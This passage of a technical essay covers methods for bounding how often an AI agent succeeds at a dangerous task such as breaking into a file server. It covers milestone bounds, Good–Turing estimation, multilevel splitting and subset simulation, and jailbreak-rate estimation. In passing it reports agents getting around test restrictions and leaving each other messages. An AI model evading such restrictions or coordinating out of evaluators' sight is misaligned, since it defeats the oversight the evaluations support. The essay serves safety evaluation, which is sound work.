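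A milestone bound is therefore precise only if the argument that excludes other routes is very strong. Suppose an evaluator is 99% sure that no other route exists, and thinks that if one does, it would work in one run out of ten. The chance of success by an unlisted route is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%, about 17 times the chain bound. To get it below the chain bound, the evaluator would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the list is complete. The studies of fault trees give little reason to trust anyone's judgment that far.

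A partial argument can still reduce the number of runs needed to bound the success rate. Suppose the evaluator can show that every route needs a foothold on the network and that the agent gets one in at most 5% of runs. If 300 runs from a suitably favorable foothold then all fail, the success rate from a foothold is at most about 1%, and the success rate by any route is at most 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. End-to-end testing would take about 6,000 runs, all failures, to reach the same limit.

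### Estimating how many successes would use a new route

If an agent succeeds fairly often, its successes provide evidence about routes that nobody has seen yet. The usual method is Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

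Suppose an evaluator sorts 40 successes by route, and six of them used a route that no other success used. The estimated share of further successes that would use a new route is 6/40, or about 15%. This is because each success can be treated as the next one after the other 39, and for six of the 40, the route does not appear among those 39. If the routes seen so far have a combined success rate of r, the total success rate is about r/0.85, or 18% higher.

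An estimate from 40 successes is very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with 95% confidence, the error after N observations is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N). For 40 successes, this bound is 83 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. Lowering it to five points would take more than 10,000 successes. The guarantee covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a result that the average squared error is below 1/N. For 40 successes, this implies a typical error of at most 16 points, which is still as large as the estimate itself.

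The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the routes. If any difference in the commands makes a new route, nearly every success is unique and the estimate is close to 100%. If "breaks into the server" counts as a single route, the estimate may be zero, even though the agent keeps finding new ways to break in. The evaluator should choose categories that match the claim being made, so when correcting a milestone estimate, they should count two successes as the same route only if the same chain of milestones covers both.

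### From fuzzing to AI agents

Böhme brought Good–Turing estimation and related methods from ecology into software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. Böhme treats each input as an insect caught in a survey and the input's path through the program as the insect's species. In a test of an image-processing library, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 paths had appeared only once, which put the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path at about seven in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

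The fuzzer found no crashes in that program after a week. The method still gives an estimate because it sorts all the inputs by the behavior they cause, not just those that cause a crash. A crash would be a new kind of behavior, so the chance that the next input causes one can't be higher than the chance that it causes any new behavior.

An evaluator could likewise sort failed agent runs by what the agent tried, but this wouldn't improve on the 3/n bound. After 125 million inputs without a crash, 3/n is 0.024 in a million, about 30 times lower than the estimated chance of a new path, because most new paths are harmless. Sorting the failures is more useful as a warning. If many failed runs each tried something that no other run tried, the agent's repertoire is larger than the sample shows, and the evaluator's list of routes is probably incomplete.

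These estimates assume that the chance of each kind of observation stays the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers break this assumption by building on inputs that found something new. Ten minutes into the test of the image library, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that the fuzzer would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Agents that leave each other messages, as in the OpenAI and AISI incidents, could cause similar jumps.

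Researchers have since used Good–Turing ideas to study AI systems. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a system has encountered only a few times, as well as those it has never encountered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that an agent's next run will show a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. This bound holds no matter when the tester decides to stop. With an ordinary bound, a tester who checks after every run and stops as soon as the bound looks low enough will stop too early more often than the stated confidence level allows.

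They tried the method on about 5,000 records of people working with coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. At the start, the chance that a session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. Certifying that this chance had fallen below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. An evaluator could apply the same method to routes by counting each success on a new route as a new kind of failure, but arguments that a model can't do something usually need limits far below 10%.

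Someone also has to read and label the runs. Li and colleagues tested a version in which an automatic labeler does most of the work and a random sample of its labels is checked. This cut the number of checked labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. Checking every label may be cheaper for agents, since each run is expensive and AI judges already classify routes fairly accurately.

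### Borrowing successes from another agent

If an agent has never succeeded, there are no successful routes to sort, so the Good–Turing estimate is undefined (zero divided by zero). The method of Li and colleagues still gives a bound, but like 3/n, it depends only on the number of runs. An evaluator might instead examine which routes a stronger model, or the same model with expert help, used when it succeeded.

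This assumes that the agent would divide its successes among the routes in the same proportions, but the benchmark audits suggest otherwise. In ExploitGym, the share of flags that models captured through the supplied flaw ranged from 36% to 83%. A stronger agent may rarely use a shortcut because it can complete the intended route, whereas a weaker agent may have no other way to succeed. Expert help also distorts the proportions, since experts tend to steer agents toward routes the experts already know.

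If an evaluator knows how the proportions differ, they can correct for the difference by weighting each borrowed success. Suppose a shortcut would account for half of the weaker agent's successes but only one in 200 of the stronger agent's. Each borrowed success that uses the shortcut must then count 100 times. But a sample of 40 borrowed successes has an 82% chance of containing none that use the shortcut, and weighting can't correct for a route that is missing from the sample.

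*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage. Its method changes a language model so that a rare failure becomes common, then weights the results to recover the original probability. The modified model has to make all the important ways of failing more common by similar factors. If it misses one, a few results get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

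The weights also become hard to use on long runs, because the ratios between two models' token probabilities multiply. If one model gives each token a probability 1% higher than the other does, the overall ratio after 10,000 tokens is more than 10⁴³.

Borrowed successes are still a good way to find routes. If the stronger agent succeeds by a new route even once, the evaluator can add that route to the list and test the weaker agent on it directly. But if the stronger agent finds no new routes, that doesn't put an upper bound on how often the weaker agent would succeed by an unlisted route.

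### Following a progress score instead of a list

Multilevel splitting and subset simulation can estimate the probability of rare successes without a list of routes. They use a progress score, which measures how far a run has got. In an adaptive version of multilevel splitting, the evaluator might start 100 runs and record the highest score each one reaches. The algorithm sets a level at the tenth-lowest of these scores, drops the ten runs that didn't pass it, and replaces them with copies of surviving runs. Each copy starts from the moment the original passed the level, then continues independently. Since 90 of the 100 runs passed the level, the first factor in the estimated probability of success is 0.9. The algorithm repeats these steps at higher levels until every run has passed the top one, then counts how many reach the goal.

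*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) sets out the calculation. Writing S for the highest score and L₁ to Lₖ for the levels,

P(S ≥ Lₖ) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ Lₖ | S ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

Subset simulation uses the same product but generates new samples by making small random changes to the surviving ones.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* proves that a correctly implemented splitting algorithm is right on average for any score, as long as every goal state scores above the top level. An evaluator can always ensure this by giving goal states the highest score, so a run that finds the backup copy counts as having passed every level.

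A correct implementation must handle ties between runs carefully. In one test, a version that mishandled ties gave an average estimate almost 100 times too low. Ties would be common among agent runs if the score were only the number of milestones passed.

In practice, the algorithm can still miss a route if the score is poorly chosen. Suppose the score counts milestones on the way to the file server. The algorithm will copy runs that have found the password and drop runs that are searching the backups, because they still score zero. Most repetitions will then give an estimate that is too low, which is the "apparent bias" described earlier.

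The earlier experiment with a particle and two channels shows how strong this effect can be. At the lowest temperature shown, about three-quarters of the true probability came from the upper channel. Among repetitions with at least one success, all the successful paths went through that channel in only about 0.04% of cases when the score was horizontal position, compared with about half when it was distance from the starting point.

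*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* reports a second experiment, in which the researchers varied the number of pathways. Four different scores performed about equally well with one pathway, but horizontal position did much worse than the other three when there were two. The researchers conclude that the large errors came from having two pathways, not from the probability being small.

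They recommend using several scores and adding repetitions until the confidence intervals overlap. In the first experiment, at an even lower temperature, six million repetitions were not enough. Intervals that don't overlap reveal a problem, but the estimate can still be wrong when they do, because all the scores may favor the same route.

Subset simulation has the same weakness. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when a system can fail in several separate ways, the samples can get trapped around one of them. To counter this, they preserve samples in several directions at each level. An evaluator of agents could similarly keep some runs of each kind, such as those looking for passwords and those searching backups, but would have to recognize a promising kind of run before it succeeds.

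The ideal progress score is the probability that a run will succeed from its current state. With that score, a run searching the right backup folder would rank high even without a password. But the probability at the start of the task is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Divergent Paths* (2026) estimates the probability from a small set of completed runs of the same task, each labeled as a success or a failure. The method needs examples of both, so it is of little use for a task that an agent has always failed.

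### Rare-event methods for language models

These methods are new to AI research. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, describes the field as "still in its infancy". Since then, researchers have applied multilevel splitting to rare events in language models, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) used subset simulation to find prompts that lead to increasingly severe responses. No published study appears to have applied either method to a multi-step agent task, although Højmark and colleagues called for work in this direction in 2024.

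*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the lack of a natural progress score in a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It scores a conversation by its closeness to known jailbreaks in the internal representation of a safety model. Under the main test conditions, the estimates differed from reference probabilities by an average of 2.6%, though the references themselves were uncertain by about 28%.

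The score doesn't catch every jailbreak, so Wang and colleagues apply a correction:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring conversations that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that get a high score. The product of the first two terms is the probability of a high-scoring jailbreak, so dividing by recall serves the same purpose as dividing the chain probability by f, and it has the same limitation. To measure recall, the researchers need labeled jailbreaks that represent the ones they want to count, just as an evaluator needs successful runs to measure f. A new type of jailbreak that is far from all the known ones could get a low score and also be missing from the labeled data.

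Cost is another obstacle. Wang and colleagues say that estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes about 10 million samples with direct testing and 100,000 with subset simulation. At $10 each, 100,000 agent runs would cost $1 million. Copies that start partway through a task would cost less, and an evaluator who accepts a larger error needs fewer runs. The evaluator must also be able to save and restore everything that affects a run, which is easy for a simulated machine but usually impossible for a live website.

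### Removing every other route from the test

An evaluator can try to remove unlisted routes instead of estimating how often an agent uses them. The test network might have no internet access, backups or spare credentials, and might accept only a short list of commands. If the listed milestones are then the only way to reach the goal, the single-path assumption is true in the test, and the chain bound covers every success there.

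The restrictions need testing, since OpenAI's agents got around theirs. An evaluator should also run the whole task in the restricted environment, preferably with stronger agents, and check how the agents achieved any success. If no run finds another route, that is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

Even if the restrictions work perfectly, real networks may contain routes that the test network lacks, as in the earlier example of the deleted backup copy. The relative error can be far larger when the chain bound is tiny. Suppose the chain bound in the test is one in 16,600, but one in 50 real networks keeps a readable copy of the file, which the agent would find in a quarter of its runs. This adds 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.5 percentage points, to the success rate across real networks, which is about 80 times the chain bound. More runs on the restricted network would not reveal this, because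 that network has no readable copy.

Software testers have the same problem. Böhme points out that the statistical guarantees cover only the inputs a fuzzer can generate, and that most fuzzers don't vary the program's surroundings, such as the operating system or the date. Böhme compares this to surveying insects with a net that lets the smallest species through.

The method of Li and colleagues allows test tasks to differ from real ones, provided the evaluator knows how much more common each task is in real use than in the test, and this ratio stays below a fixed limit. The ratio is infinite for any kind of network that exists in the real world but never appears in the test. Drawing at least a tenth of the test tasks from the real distribution prevents this, because the ratio then cannot exceed ten. This requires a representative sample of real networks, including carelessly run ones, and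 the evaluator has to accept more runs or a looser bound.

Restrictions can also make the listed route harder. Without internet access, an agent can't look up documentation or download a tool, so it may pass each milestone less often than it would in real use. If it passes each of four milestones half as often, the product of the pass rates is a sixteenth of what it would be with access. A bound from the restricted test could then be too low even for the listed route.

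A restricted test is most informative when the real system has the same restrictions. A company might run an agent on an internal network that accepts only certain commands, and test it on an exact copy of that network. The bound then applies as long as the restrictions stay in place and work. But the safety argument depends on those restrictions as well as on what the agent can't do, and it doesn't cover someone who runs the same model on an ordinary computer with internet access.
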